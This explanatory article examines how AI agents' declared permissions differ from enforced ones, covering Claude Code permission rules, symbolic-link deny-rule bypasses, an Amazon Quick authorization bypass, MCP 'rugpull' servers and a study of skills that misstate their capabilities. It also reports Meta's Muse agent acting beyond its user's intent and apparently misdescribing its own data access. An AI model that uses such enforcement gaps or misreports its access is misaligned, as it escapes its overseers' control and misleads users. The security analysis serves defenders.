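# When an AI agent's declared permissions differ from the enforced ones

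## What an agent is told, what the system enforces, and what is authorised

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The model only produces text. To open a file or query a database, it writes a request in a fixed format, called a tool call. The program around the model, called the harness, reads the request and either runs it or refuses. The harness then returns the result to the model as text, and the model chooses its next step.

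People who deploy agents usually write down what each one may do. They put this in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the model's input), a settings file, a tool's description, or a manifest, which is a structured file listing the permissions of an agent or tool. These are all declarations, meaning statements to the agent or its users about what the agent may or may not do. Other software determines what the agent can do by allowing or blocking each action it attempts. Different people often maintain the declarations and this software, so the two can disagree. For example, an agent might be told it may save a file, then get an error when it tries. It might also be told not to access a database table while using a login that gives it access.

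### A reporting agent and the checks on its actions

Take a company's reporting agent, which drafts a weekly summary of sales. Its manifest has two lines:

```
allow   read, write   reports/
deny    read          payroll table
```

The operator pastes these lines into the system prompt, and no other software reads them. The agent has a file tool, a shell (a command line for running other programs) and a tool for querying the company database.

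Suppose the agent proposes to save a file in reports/. The harness checks the tool call against its rules. If the call passes, the file tool sends a write request to the operating system, which checks whether the account the agent runs under may write in that folder. If the agent proposes a database query instead, the harness passes it to a tool server, a separate program that offers tools to agents and may impose its own limits. The server logs in to the database with a credential, and the cloud provider's access policy, or the database's own permissions, determines what that credential gives access to. The harness, the operating system, the tool server, and the cloud provider's policy or the database's permissions are all enforcement points.

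In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe the operating system as limiting the privileges of the whole agent process, while the harness determines which tools are available and how their use is authorised. Zhou and Zhang's survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), also covers enforcement in applications and browsers. It notes that controls on processes and web requests can catch actions that a check on tool calls misses.

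An agent's effective permission is what it can in fact do after every enforcement point has been applied. A single enforcement point can block an action on one route, but the action may have other routes. If the harness keeps the file tool out of a folder, a script that the agent starts from the shell may still read the folder, because the script accesses files directly through the operating system. An action is therefore possible if every enforcement point on at least one route allows it, and preventing it takes a block on every route. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied its reference architecture to two agent frameworks, Deep Agents and Hermes Agent, and found a shell route that the rules for the file tools did not cover.

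### Three questions about one action

Three yes-or-no questions apply to any action the reporting agent might take. Does the declaration allow it? Does enforcement let it through? Has the person or body entitled to decide authorised it?

Authorisation is the current decision of whoever is entitled to make it (the head of reporting for the reports folder, say, and the finance director for payroll), regardless of what anyone has written down or configured. It is therefore unsafe to treat the manifest as the record of what the company wants, or a working login as proof of permission. Zhou and Zhang distinguish authorisation from technical access: "Tool availability shows what can be invoked, while authorization governs what is allowed."

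They also show that a credential can remain valid after the authority behind it has ended. In their example, a user authorises the purchase of one item, and the agent delegates the job to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one. Neither exceeds its own limit, but together they can buy two. After the first purchase, the second agent still holds a valid permission but no longer has the authority to use it. The same thing happens when someone changes their mind. If the finance director withdraws access to payroll in a meeting, the manifest and the database both stay unchanged until somebody acts on the decision.

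When the declared and enforced permissions match, there is no discrepancy to notice, though both may differ from what the company now wants. When they don't match, there are four cases.

| Declaration | Enforcement | Authorised? | What is wrong | In the reporting agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allows | Blocks | Yes | Enforcement | The head of reporting wants the weekly file, but the agent's account lacks write access to reports/ |
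| Allows | Blocks | No | The manifest is stale and the block is right | The head of reporting has frozen reports/ for an audit; an administrator made it read-only and nobody edited the manifest |
| Forbids | Lets through | No | Enforcement has a gap | The agent's database login opens every table, payroll included; finance never agreed to that |
| Forbids | Lets through | Yes | The prohibition is stale | Finance has approved a headcount report and opened payroll to the agent; the old line is still in the manifest |

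The first two rows are permissions that the system refuses, and the last two are prohibitions that it doesn't enforce. In each pair, one mismatch should be fixed by changing the controls and the other by changing the text.

Let D be the set of actions the declaration allows, E the set enforcement lets through, and A the set that is authorised. A mismatch is any action that belongs to exactly one of D and E, and whether it also belongs to A determines whether the declaration or the enforcement is wrong. Zhou and Zhang give a formal condition for controls that preserve an approved policy. If A is that policy, the condition amounts to E ⊆ A, meaning that the controls let through only what the policy permits. The payroll gap in the third row breaks this condition, but the missing write access in the first row does not, because it only blocks permitted work.

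That condition does not include D, so a system can satisfy it even if every entry in its manifest is wrong. The manifest still matters because an agent plans around what it has read. A stale permission will lead it to keep trying to write to a frozen folder, and a stale prohibition will lead it to refuse finance's request for the headcount report.

The agent is badly placed to tell the rows apart. It has the manifest in its input, and it gets a result when it tries something. In the first two rows it reads the same permission and may receive the same "permission denied". In the last two it reads the same prohibition, and the same query would succeed. The rows in each pair differ only in the third column, and that answer sits with the head of reporting or the finance director. So a mismatch by itself establishes that something is out of date or misconfigured, without showing which side. (The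 wording of an error, or a message from the right person, can shift the odds.)

Sometimes the agent also doesn't know what the system enforces. It may never have tried the action, or the harness may have removed the tool, so there is no refusal to observe.

### Rules and instructions in Claude Code

Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, separates what the model is told from what the program enforces. Users can write permission rules in a settings file and instructions in a file named CLAUDE.md, which the program loads into the model's input at the start of each session. Either file can include a rule against accessing a particular folder. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program enforces the permission rules without involving the model, while text in the prompt or in CLAUDE.md affects what the model tries to do but not what the program allows.

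The order of checks makes this concrete. When the model proposes a tool call, as Anthropic sets out in its guide for developers, the program goes through six steps:

1. Hooks, which are scripts the operator supplies, can deny the call.
2. Deny rules block any call that matches them, even one that a hook approved.
3. Ask rules send a matching call out for confirmation.
4. The permission mode, a setting for the whole session, can approve entire classes of call.
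5. Allow rules approve what they match.
6. A function in the developer's own code decides whatever is left.

CLAUDE.md influences the model as it composes a call, but it does not enforce permissions. An operator who writes "never read the payroll table" there makes an attempt less likely but does not block it. Nor does an instruction in CLAUDE.md that permits an action override a deny rule. Anthropic describes the file as "context, not enforced configuration" and warns that if two instructions in it contradict each other, the model may pick one arbitrarily.

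A permission rule does not always have the effect its wording suggests. The program checks deny rules before allow rules, however specific each one is, so a rule denying all `aws` commands blocks `aws s3 ls` even if another rule allows it. In some configurations, installed extensions called mods can approve a call that a deny rule would block. A deny rule that names a whole tool removes the tool from the model's input, whereas a rule against certain uses leaves the tool in the input and blocks the matching calls.

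A rule at one enforcement point does not cover the others. For example, a rule against editing a folder blocks edits by Claude Code's own file tools and by shell commands that Claude Code recognises as writing files, but a script that opens files itself can still write there. To block such scripts, Anthropic points users to a sandbox, in which the operating system restricts shell commands and every process they start.

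The reporting agent's payroll line is hard to enforce in the harness. Suppose the query tool comes from a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A rule in the settings file can deny the whole tool by name, but the harness skips any settings-file rule for an MCP tool if the rule contains parentheses, which is where a narrower condition would go. A command-line option does accept such conditions. An operator who wants to close one table and leave the rest open should do so through the database's own permissions.

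### Declarations that restrict, grant or only describe

In somebody else's project, Claude Code applies the deny rules in the project's settings file immediately. It applies the allow rules, which grant permissions, only after the user accepts a dialog saying that they trust the folder.

A list of allowed tools is easy to misread as a limit. In Anthropic's developer kit, the `allowed_tools` setting approves the listed tools in advance, but unlisted tools stay available. If the list contains only the file-reading tool and the session is in the mode that skips permission prompts, the program still approves shell commands and file edits. Agent skills have a similar field. A skill is a document of instructions, often with scripts attached, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task, and its author can list tools to be approved in advance. Pandey and colleagues call the field "a grant,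 not a restriction". They contrast it with the permission systems of earlier software such as Android applications, where the platform stopped an application from using anything it had not requested.

The effect of leaving something out of a manifest therefore depends on the permission scheme. For example, the reporting agent's manifest does not mention a folder called archive/. An Android-style scheme would keep the agent out of that folder, while an advance-approval scheme would at most require somebody to confirm first.

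A grant can also expire while the instructions that accompany it remain in the model's input. Xia and colleagues write that naming a capability in a skill's guidance does not confer permission to use it. The host (the application running the agent) decides whether to allow each action when it arises, and may take the skill's declarations into account. They cite a documented Claude Code skill for committing code, which lists three `git` commands for advance approval. That approval covers only the turn in which someone invokes the skill, but the instructions can remain in the input afterwards, so in later turns the model may still be reading directions to run commands that no longer have advance approval.

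Other declarations describe a tool's behaviour without enforcing it. An MCP server can annotate its tools as read-only or destructive, for instance, but the maintainers call all such annotations hints on the Model Context Protocol's blog (2026). A server can label a tool read-only and still use it to delete files, so they tell developers who need a guarantee to get it from network controls or a sandbox. If the server is trustworthy, the harness can still use the labels to skip confirmation prompts for read-only tools. For any new label, the maintainers propose asking whether it is useful only if it is true. If so, they say, it belongs in the authorisation layer or the runtime, where software can enforce it.

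A declaration's wording is a poor guide to which kind it is. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a file in which a website states what visiting agents may do. The file can flatly prohibit clicking a certain button or set a limit of ten posts an hour, but by design it prescribes no enforcement. Developers can choose to make an agent's browser software check the rules about particular page elements mechanically. The file's broader guidelines, such as a ban on sending direct messages to users, go to the model as text, and nothing guarantees compliance.

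Other designs connect the manifest to the controls that enforce it. *SkillGuard* (2026) applies the Android permission model to skills and pairs each skill's manifest with permission checks at run time. *AgentBound* (2025) does something similar for MCP servers. When a server needs an environment variable that its manifest does not cover, the policy engine prompts the user and adds the permission to the manifest. If a system of this kind used the two lines of the reporting agent's manifest, the second line would keep the agent out of payroll on every route the system covers, whereas the same line in a system prompt would depend on the model's compliance.

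## Where declarations and enforcement part, and how often

Even a manifest with controls behind it can be wrong. The control may be placed where a caller can bypass it, or it may compare file names when the same file has two. Someone may change a tool without updating the manifest. Few of the documented cases needed an attacker. In most of them, a researcher, an administrator or an ordinary user found that a setting didn't do what its label suggested.

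### A rule enforced in only one place

Amazon Quick is a business-intelligence service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that includes AI chat agents. Administrators can use its custom permissions feature to turn off the chat agents for some users or a whole account. BugBoard's *QuickSight Authorization Bypass*, a copy of a researcher's bug report, quotes documentation in which AWS promised that this would completely disable chat for those users. AWS also listed "consistent enforcement" among the feature's benefits.

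For a period in early 2026, Amazon Quick's web interface hid the chat window from users who were denied access to chat agents, but the server didn't check whether they were allowed to chat. Jason Kao, the founder of Fog Security, set custom permissions to deny every chat-agent capability across an account. He signed in as an ordinary user and sent the prompt "Tell me about mangoes" straight to the server. The agent answered normally, according to Help Net Security's *Amazon Quick authorization bypass let users reach blocked AI chat agents* (2026).

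This rule limited how people could use an agent, but the same mistake can affect an agent's tools. If the reporting agent's query tool only leaves the payroll table out of the list it displays, a query that names that table will still reach the database.

Quick's administrators had no other way to restrict chat. AWS customers usually restrict access through central access policies, but those policies do not apply to features inside Quick, so an explicit deny in one had no effect on chat. AWS also creates a default chat agent when a customer activates Quick, so even accounts whose administrators wanted no AI had an agent to reach.

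Fog Security reported the flaw on 4 March 2026, and AWS finished fixing it on 12 March. The same request now returns the error code "AGENT_ACCESS_DENIED". AWS rated the severity as "none", did not notify customers and published no advisory. Kao objected that administrators had relied on a restriction that did not work. AWS replied in May that no customer data had been at risk and that customers did not need to take any action.

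AWS's reply is about data, but Kao's complaint is mainly about whether customers could trust their own settings, and on that point it stands. The flaw stayed within each customer's account, as Help Net Security reported. But a company that had assured an auditor that its staff could not use AI chat would have been wrong regardless of what happened to its data, and because AWS said nothing, the company had no way to find out.

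The problem is older than AI agents. In *Android Permissions Demystified*, Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011) describe a library that runs inside each Android application and sometimes checks permissions before passing a request to the operating system. An application can bypass the library and contact the system process directly, so they conclude that the checks belong in the system process, which the application does not control.

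### Another name for the same file

A correctly placed check can still miss a denied file if the agent reaches it through a symbolic link, a small file that points to another file. Opening the link opens the target. Suppose the company also keeps its payroll data in `finance/payroll.csv`, and a harness rule denies access to that path. If the reports folder contains a link to it named `staff.csv`, a harness that compares only the requested path with the rule will find no match, and the operating system will open the payroll file.

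At least twice, Claude Code has been able to reach files that a user had denied it. OSV's *GHSA-66m2-gx93-v996* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a flaw that let the program reach a denied file through a symbolic link. The flaw is catalogued as CVE-2025-59829 and was fixed in version 1.0.120. Four months later, NVD's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, described much the same flaw in versions before 2.1.7. Neither entry explains whether the first fix missed some cases or a later change undid it.

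Both flaws have a severity score of 2.3 out of 10, which is low. The score reflects that exploiting them requires particular conditions and exposes limited data. That is a reasonable general rating, but it doesn't account for what a particular user relied on the deny rule to protect.

These requests went through the route that the rule was supposed to cover, so closing the shell would not have helped. The usual fix is for the program to follow a link to its final target before applying the rule. Databases have a similar problem, because a view (a stored query that behaves like a table) built on the payroll table can expose salaries under another name.

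### Changes on one side only

Many incorrect declarations were accurate when written. Until August 2026, each new AI capability in Amazon Quick was available to all users on release, and administrators could restrict it only afterwards. An administrator might block every existing AI feature and find a new one available a month later, without having changed any settings. AWS's *Amazon Quick adds deny by default for custom permissions* (2026) announced an option that blocks new capabilities at launch. Administrators must turn it on by restricting a category of capability in a permissions profile and assigning the profile to users. This also blocks the category's existing capabilities until the administrator allows them again.

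Tool servers can change in the same way. An agent's host gets the list of available tools from the MCP server, not from the operator's manifest. If the reporting agent's database server adds a tool for exporting whole tables, and the harness accepts every tool from that server, the agent can export tables even though nobody decided that it should. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, point out that the protocol specifies how the parts communicate but does not itself enforce access control.

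They also describe "rugpull" attacks, in which someone alters a server after users have come to trust it. One incident they list involved an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that secretly copied attackers on every message it sent. A manifest line allowing the agent to send email through that server would have looked correct the whole time.

Skills have a similar weakness in the outside software they depend on. Pandey and colleagues found 2,871 skills with such dependencies, and 2,830 of them relied on at least one package without pinning it to a specific version. When that package changes, the skill can behave differently even though its author has edited nothing.

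Permissions can also outlast the user's consent. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) survey agents that keep memories, credentials and permissions from one session to the next. They warn that a stored credential may keep granting access after the user meant that access to end. An old summary in the agent's memory can also override newer evidence because the agent's search retrieves it more strongly.

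Such a summary can itself be a stale declaration. Suppose the reporting agent saved a note in spring that it may write to the reports folder. If the head of reporting freezes the folder in autumn and somebody corrects the manifest, the note will still contain the old permission. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on persistent agents and found more research on storing and retrieving information than on governing it or giving it up. They don't claim the collection is exhaustive, so the count only roughly indicates where research has gone.

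A change on one side can just as easily leave the agent without a permission that its manifest declares. If the IT department moves the reports folder to another drive and forgets to give the agent's account access to it, the manifest will still list access to the folder, but the operating system will deny it.

### Permissions that a manifest cannot express

Sometimes a manifest cannot be accurate because its format has no term for a permission. For example, the field that lists a skill's pre-approved tools cannot express access to credentials or environment variables (settings that a program inherits from its session, often including secret keys). A developer can mention this access in a free-text compatibility note, but software cannot reliably check the note against a script.

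The standard skill format gives authors no place to declare credentials, environment access or required permissions. This is a serious omission, since Pandey and colleagues found evidence of credential access in 13% of the skills they scanned. They count four proposals to add such terms to the standard. The SkillGuard framework has its own permission vocabulary, but that doesn't help an author who uses the standard format.

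Other formats have a term for the permission, but it covers more than the program needs. Felt and colleagues counted 134 permissions in Android 2.2 for a programming interface of 8,648 methods, many of which needed no permission. An internet radio application that needed to reach only one web address had to request access to the whole network.

Suppose the reporting agent's manifest had a single yes-or-no entry for the database. "No" would stop the agent from reading sales figures, so whoever filled in the manifest would have to write "yes", which would also cover payroll. Only the system prompt would then forbid the agent from reading payroll. An operator who relies on Claude Code's settings file to restrict an MCP query tool has the same problem.

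### Settings that users misread

A control can work as its developers intended and still allow something the user never meant to permit. In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed to an offer and gave the buyer Robb's home address, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard" (2026). When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse messaged him "Yep, I'm here!", though Robb was out and knew nothing about it.

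SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* recounts that Muse offered Robb a choice between one-time and standing permission to send Marketplace messages, and he chose "Allow Always". He later learned that this covered a reply template containing the pickup address, which he had supplied. He had expected Muse to ask again before it accepted an offer or arranged a visit. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that Meta concluded there was "no breach of privacy controls". According to Robb, Meta plans to make the permission prompt clearer.

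If Meta's account is right, the declared and enforced permissions both allowed Muse to arrange the visit, but Robb had not authorised it. The action was in D and E but not in A, so a test that compared the setting with Muse's behaviour would have found nothing wrong.

The problem arose because the permission to send messages also covered messages that accept a price or give away an address, while Robb understood it as permission to answer questions about the keyboard.

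Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (November 2026) says Muse needs the user's approval for every purchase, while for other tasks users can choose whether it asks and how long a permission lasts. It promises that "each yes covers only what you approved". That promise would not have settled Robb's complaint, because he and Meta disagreed about what his yes had covered. Asking more often may not be enough either. Pandey and colleagues cite evidence that people get used to permission warnings, so a prompt probably has to name the channel and state the consequences of agreeing.

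Another of Robb's problems looks more like an unenforced prohibition. For a different item, Muse seemingly suggested to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged the error but didn't say whether any software besides the model was supposed to enforce the minimum.

A second complaint about Muse is disputed. Jason Aten, a columnist at *Inc.*, had Muse on his Mac when it proposed an article based on a private text conversation. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* reports that Muse told him it had seen only incoming notifications and had no access to his chat history. Aten then found that it was copying the Mac's message database. He says he never gave it the access this requires. The Los Angeles Times reports that Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the feature "entirely opt-in" and said a user must turn on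 two separate settings.

If Aten is right, Muse reached data it had no permission to read, whereas Stone's account would mean that the settings were on and Aten had overlooked them. The published accounts do not establish who is right. In either case, Aten's evidence indicates that Muse described its access incorrectly.

### How often skills misstate what they can do

There does not seem to be a good count of how often declared and enforced permissions differ in working agents. Individual cases can show that a cause exists, but they are little help in estimating how common it is. Surveys by security vendors are weak evidence because respondents may not know about the mismatches in their own systems, and the vendor usually sells a remedy.

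Vendor scans have a firmer basis, but they can still leave unclear how often declarations and enforcement differ. Errico and colleagues cite Knostic, a security company, which found more than 1,800 MCP servers on the public internet without authentication. The count doesn't show what share of all servers these were, or what their operators had declared about them.

The study of agent skills that Pandey and colleagues published in October 2026 comes closest to a count of these mismatches. In July and August, they scanned 6,309 listings from two marketplaces, 3,947 from skillsmp and 2,362 from ClawHub. They deliberately left out the most popular skills, which already receive scrutiny, and those that nobody used. The percentages therefore describe the sample, not either marketplace as a whole.

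In the static part of the scan, a language model read every file in a skill and listed the capabilities it found evidence for, such as running shell commands or sending data over a network. In the runtime part, an agent used the skill in a sandbox while other software recorded its processes, tool calls and network traffic. A model from a different company then assessed most of the recordings. All but three skills went through the runtime part, whether or not they looked suspicious.

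The static analysis found evidence of shell access in half the skills, but only 770 (12.7%) of the 6,061 skills with readable metadata listed any tools for advance approval.

For those 770, the researchers compared the list with the capabilities the model had inferred, covering only five kinds of capability that both could express. They excluded credentials and environment variables because the format gives authors no way to declare them.

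| Declaration compared with inferred capability | Skills | Share of the 770 |
|---|---|---|
| Understated only | 300 | 39% |
| Overstated only | 147 | 19% |
| Understated one kind and overstated another | 157 | 20% |
| Matched | 166 | 22% |

Of the skills that declared permissions, 59% understated at least one and 39% overstated at least one. The understatements mostly concerned shell commands and network access, while the overstatements mostly concerned reading files.

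Among skills that declared their tools, 88% on ClawHub understated what they could do, compared with 31% on skillsmp, even though ClawHub skills were nearly twice as likely to declare tools. The overall figure of 59% therefore depends heavily on how many skills came from each marketplace.

The field only grants approval in advance, so a skill that runs a shell command without listing the shell has not exceeded a limit. Any confirmation prompt for the shell stays in place, and an author who wants the user to see it has a good reason to leave the shell off the list. The study would still count that omission as an understatement, which makes the figure easy to misread. Overstatements have a more direct effect, because they remove prompts for tools the skill does not appear to need.

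The study compared the declarations with a model's reading of the files, not with enforcement. Whether a skill can run a shell command depends on the harness, account and sandbox of the session that loads it. The 59% is therefore not the share of skills that exceed their permissions, and it can't be turned into a rate of refused permissions or unenforced prohibitions.

The runtime evidence gives the result only modest support. Among the declaring skills, 91 used at least one of the comparable capabilities in the sandbox, and 54 of those used a kind they had not listed. But most skills ran only once, with no control run to separate the skill's behaviour from the testing agent's. In a smaller group with control runs, every control run showed shell use and environment access, so those two observations provide no evidence about the skills in that group.

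The largest gap between the two parts of the study is in shell access. The static part found evidence of it in half the skills, but the sandbox recorded shell use in only 518, about one in twelve. Pandey and colleagues explain that a single session exercises only some of the paths through a skill's code, which is surely part of the reason. But the count of 518 may be unreliable. The sandbox also recorded environment reads in exactly 518 skills, and a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the same number of skills in the static part. If these are the same skills, and they are the ones with control runs, the count may mostly reflect the testing agent's own behavior. Pandey and colleagues do not say whether they are.

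The two methods also found different problems. At least one method flagged 3,339 skills as risky, whether malicious or not, but both flagged only 978 of them. Reading the files identified unvetted outside components in 703 skills, while the sandbox runs identified them in one. The sandbox runs found 730 skills in which a compromise spread beyond the component where it began, compared with 526 found by reading the files. A separate check found setup scripts that write lasting configuration for the agent but that no skill file mentions. A sandbox run never starts such a script, so it cannot show what the script does.

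The main uncertainty is the accuracy of the capability labels. The model wrote them as free text, and the researchers then sorted 70 different labels into eleven groups. In 89 repeat scans, the scanner reached the same verdict on whether a skill was malicious 84% of the time. Human reviewers also read 140 apparently harmless skills in full and found no missed threats. But both checks concerned malice, and the paper reports no similar test of the labels behind the 59%.

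Metano Labs, where three of the five authors work, built and operates the scanner. No outside party has evaluated it, and the company has not released the full results or the prompts. The paper discloses all this, but a large gap between declarations and capabilities makes a scanner look more useful. The 12.7% figure is more reliable than the 59% because checking whether an author filled in a field doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

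### Why Android applications asked for too much

A well-known error in Android applications was requesting more permissions than they needed. Felt and colleagues built a tool called Stowaway to measure this. To learn which permissions Android 2.2 enforced, they first modified the system to log its permission checks and ran automated tests that covered 85% of its programming interface. Stowaway then identified the calls an application made, looked up the permissions those calls required, and compared them with the ones the application had requested.

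"Android Permissions Demystified" examined 940 Android applications and found that about a third requested unnecessary permissions. More than half of these had just one extra permission, and 6% had more than four.

Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference between Android applications and skills to enforcement. An Android developer who left out a necessary permission would probably discover the omission when the system blocked a call and the application failed, but declaring an unnecessary permission caused no failure. A skill's author who omits a permission gets no such warning.

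Poor documentation also encouraged Android developers to request more permissions than they needed. The official documentation contained six errors and gave permission requirements for only 78 methods, while the tests found requirements for 1,259. Developers had to rely on guesses and message boards, and Felt and colleagues found that they sometimes added permissions to try to make an application work.

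The two studies' error rates can't be compared directly. Stowaway looked only for excessive requests and checked them against rules the researchers had observed in the operating system. The skills study looked for errors in both directions but relied on a model's inferences. Both measured excessive requests, with fairly similar results. About a third of the Android applications requested too much, as did 39% of the skills that declared permissions. The skills stand out for their omissions, many of which Android's permission checks would have exposed before release.

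## What a declaration and an observed result tell an agent

Researchers can compare thousands of manifests, but an agent in the middle of a task usually has only one declaration, such as a line allowing it to write to the reports folder, and one result, such as an error when it tries. It can use these to estimate whether the action will succeed and whether the person entitled to decide currently authorises it.

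What an agent is able to do can differ from what it is authorised to do. Its account may be unable to save a report that the head of reporting wants, or its login may open a payroll table that finance has decided it shouldn't use. An observed result is direct evidence of what the agent can do, but it is evidence of authorisation only to the extent that somebody keeps the enforced permissions in line with current decisions.

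*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for adjusting an agent's authority as conditions change, makes the same distinction. A change in operating conditions can affect whether an action will run, but it affects whether the agent may take that action only if the policy depends on that condition. For example, a database outage stops the payroll query but doesn't change finance's decision.

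Voice agents have a similar problem. In *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026) treat a spoken command as a good basis for action only if the speaker was addressing the agent, was entitled to make the request, and said what the agent thinks it heard. An agent that correctly hears a guest say "Unlock the door" may still be wrong to unlock it, because the guest may not be entitled to ask.

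### How much one denial shows

Suppose the reporting agent tries to save its file and gets a denial, which is a response reporting that a rule blocked the action, as distinct from a fault or a timeout. The head of reporting may have withdrawn permission, or the account may simply be misconfigured. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each explanation after the result. Let W mean that the permission is no longer in force, and R be the result:

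```
                        P(R | W) × P(W)
P(W | R) = ---------------------------------------------
            P(R | W) × P(W)  +  P(R | not W) × P(not W)
```

P(W) is the probability, before the result, that the permission is gone, and P(R | W) is the probability of seeing that result if it is. The probabilities and costs from here on are illustrative, not measured.

Suppose 5% of declared permissions are no longer in force. Attempts to use those permissions produce a denial 98% of the time, while attempts to use permissions still in force produce one 2% of the time because of a misconfiguration. Out of 1,000 declared permissions, 50 are no longer in force, and 49 of those give a denial. The other 950 are still in force, and 19 of those give a denial. Since 49 of the 68 denials come from permissions no longer in force, a single denial raises the probability that the permission is gone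 from 5% to 72%.

The 98% depends heavily on the low rate of mistaken denials. Most declared permissions still hold, so even a low rate produces a fair number of mistaken denials. In a badly maintained system that denied 10% of valid permissions, the same denial would raise the probability only to 34%.

After a second, independent denial, the probability that the permission is no longer valid would rise from 72% to 99%. Of the 49 permissions that are no longer valid, 48 would produce another denial, compared with fewer than one of the 19 that are still valid.

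An immediate retry doesn't supply that second denial. Two denials are independent only if, given the true state of the permission, the first doesn't make the second more likely. But an account that lacked write access a second ago still lacks it, and the retry runs the same check against the same rule. If misconfigurations last until somebody fixes them, the agent will see all 68 denials again and the probability will stay at 72%. If half of the mistaken denials clear up by themselves and all the correct ones persist, a second denial raises it to 84%.

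*AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language-model agents to forecast events, instructs them to check whether a search result contains new facts or repeats the same underlying source. For the reporting agent, a notice in the department calendar about an audit freeze would be new evidence, but a denial from a second file server might not be. If both servers look up permissions in the same staff directory, one wrong entry there will cause both denials.

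### How much an unexpected success shows

Suppose finance has prohibited an agent from accessing payroll data, but a query the agent runs for sales figures also returns salaries because somebody built the sales view carelessly. The agent now knows that its login can read payroll data, but this doesn't mean finance has withdrawn the prohibition.

If there is initially a 10% chance that finance has lifted its prohibition on payroll queries, and these queries always succeed once allowed, then a successful query is some evidence that the prohibition was lifted. The strength of that evidence depends on how often enforcement fails to block queries while the prohibition is still in force.

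| Live prohibitions that enforcement would miss | Chance that finance withdrew the prohibition, after a success |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 30% | 27% |
| 1% | 92% |

In the top row, no software enforces the rule, so the query would succeed whatever finance had decided, and the agent learns nothing about the decision. The reporting agent is in this position because its payroll line exists only in the system prompt. An agent can reasonably infer that an action is allowed from the fact that it succeeded only where a control works, and the agent often can't tell whether one does.

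Being fairly confident in the control isn't enough to conclude from a successful query that finance has withdrawn the prohibition, either. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the table has a good control, one that misses 1% of forbidden queries, and a 10% chance that it has none. On average across the two cases, enforcement would miss about 11% of queries that are still forbidden, and a success would raise the probability of withdrawal to only about 50%. Most of the remaining probability is that finance still forbids access and nobody ever set up the control. People who reason from a success tend to forget that it is evidence of a missing control as well as of a changed decision.

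Language models can do this arithmetic, within limits. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning first, and that reasoning closed most of the gap. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that belief updating got worse over long interactions. But getting the inputs is probably harder for an agent than doing the arithmetic. Operators can estimate error rates from tests and logs, while an agent with one result has little evidence for estimating them.

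### Acting, asking or leaving it alone

A probability of authorisation doesn't determine what the agent should do, because the consequences matter too. Let p be the probability that the action is authorised. Suppose that completing an authorised action is worth 1, taking an unauthorised one does harm worth 20, and asking somebody costs 0.2. If the agent asks and gets a truthful answer, it acts only when the answer is yes. The expected values are:

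```
act      p − 20 × (1 − p)
ask      p − 0.2
leave    0
```

Acting is better than asking only when the expected harm from acting, 20 × (1 − p), is less than the trouble of asking, 0.2. This requires p to be above 99%. The benefit of the action doesn't affect the comparison, because an agent that asks still gets the benefit whenever the action is authorised.

Latif and colleagues derive a slightly different threshold for voice agents, 1 − κ/(G + C), where κ is the cost of asking, G the gain and C the harm. With the same numbers it gives 99.05%. The result differs because they assume that asking always secures the gain. That assumption fits a question such as "Did you say fifteen or fifty?", where either answer lets the agent go ahead, but not a request for permission, which the other person may refuse.

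There is also a lower threshold, because with these numbers asking is better than leaving the action alone only when p is above 20%. *CATWAY* (2026), a method for deciding when a robot should carry out an instruction, uses two such probability thresholds. The robot executes the instruction above the upper one, refuses below the lower one and asks in between.

After one denial, the chance that the reporting agent still has permission is 28%, so it should ask. After two independent denials, the chance is below 1% and asking is no longer worthwhile, though the agent may still need to report the problem. For payroll, the chance of permission after a successful query is only 92%, even if the control misses just 1% of forbidden queries, and the agent needs 99% to act.

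Even before any denial, the manifest's permission to write reports has only a 95% chance of being current. That is also below the 99% threshold, so the agent would ask before saving every weekly report, and its users would soon stop reading the questions. The harm figure should therefore vary by action. A harm of 20 may suit reading salaries, but saving a file in a folder with backups is much less serious. If the harm is 2, the threshold falls to 90% and the agent can rely on the manifest.

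If only half of the agent's questions get a reply, and it does nothing when there is none, the upper threshold, above which it should act without asking, falls only to 97%. The lower threshold, below which it should drop the task, doubles to 40%, so the agent with a 28% chance of still having permission would now do better to drop it than to ask. Unreliable replies therefore make asking less worthwhile when permission is unlikely, but they barely strengthen the case for acting without asking.

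Sometimes an agent can look for information before it interrupts anyone. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that is stuck on a task and can either search or submit a question to a busy person. In one worked example, the agent asks immediately when the penalty for submitting a question is 1.5 or less, after one failed search when the penalty is 3, after three when it is 8, and after six when it is 60. The reporting agent could likewise search for an audit notice before interrupting anyone.

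A search can only find a permission that somebody has already given. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of scenarios for testing when agents ask, treats asking for a missing fact and asking for permission as separate responses. An agent needs a fact when it asks which of two identically named files the user means, but it may already know every relevant fact when it asks for permission to permanently delete a file.

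### How old results lose their weight

An agent with a memory may rely on a denial from weeks ago. If there is a 2% chance each week that somebody changes the permission or how it is enforced, the chance that nothing has changed after ten weeks is 0.98^10, or about 82%.

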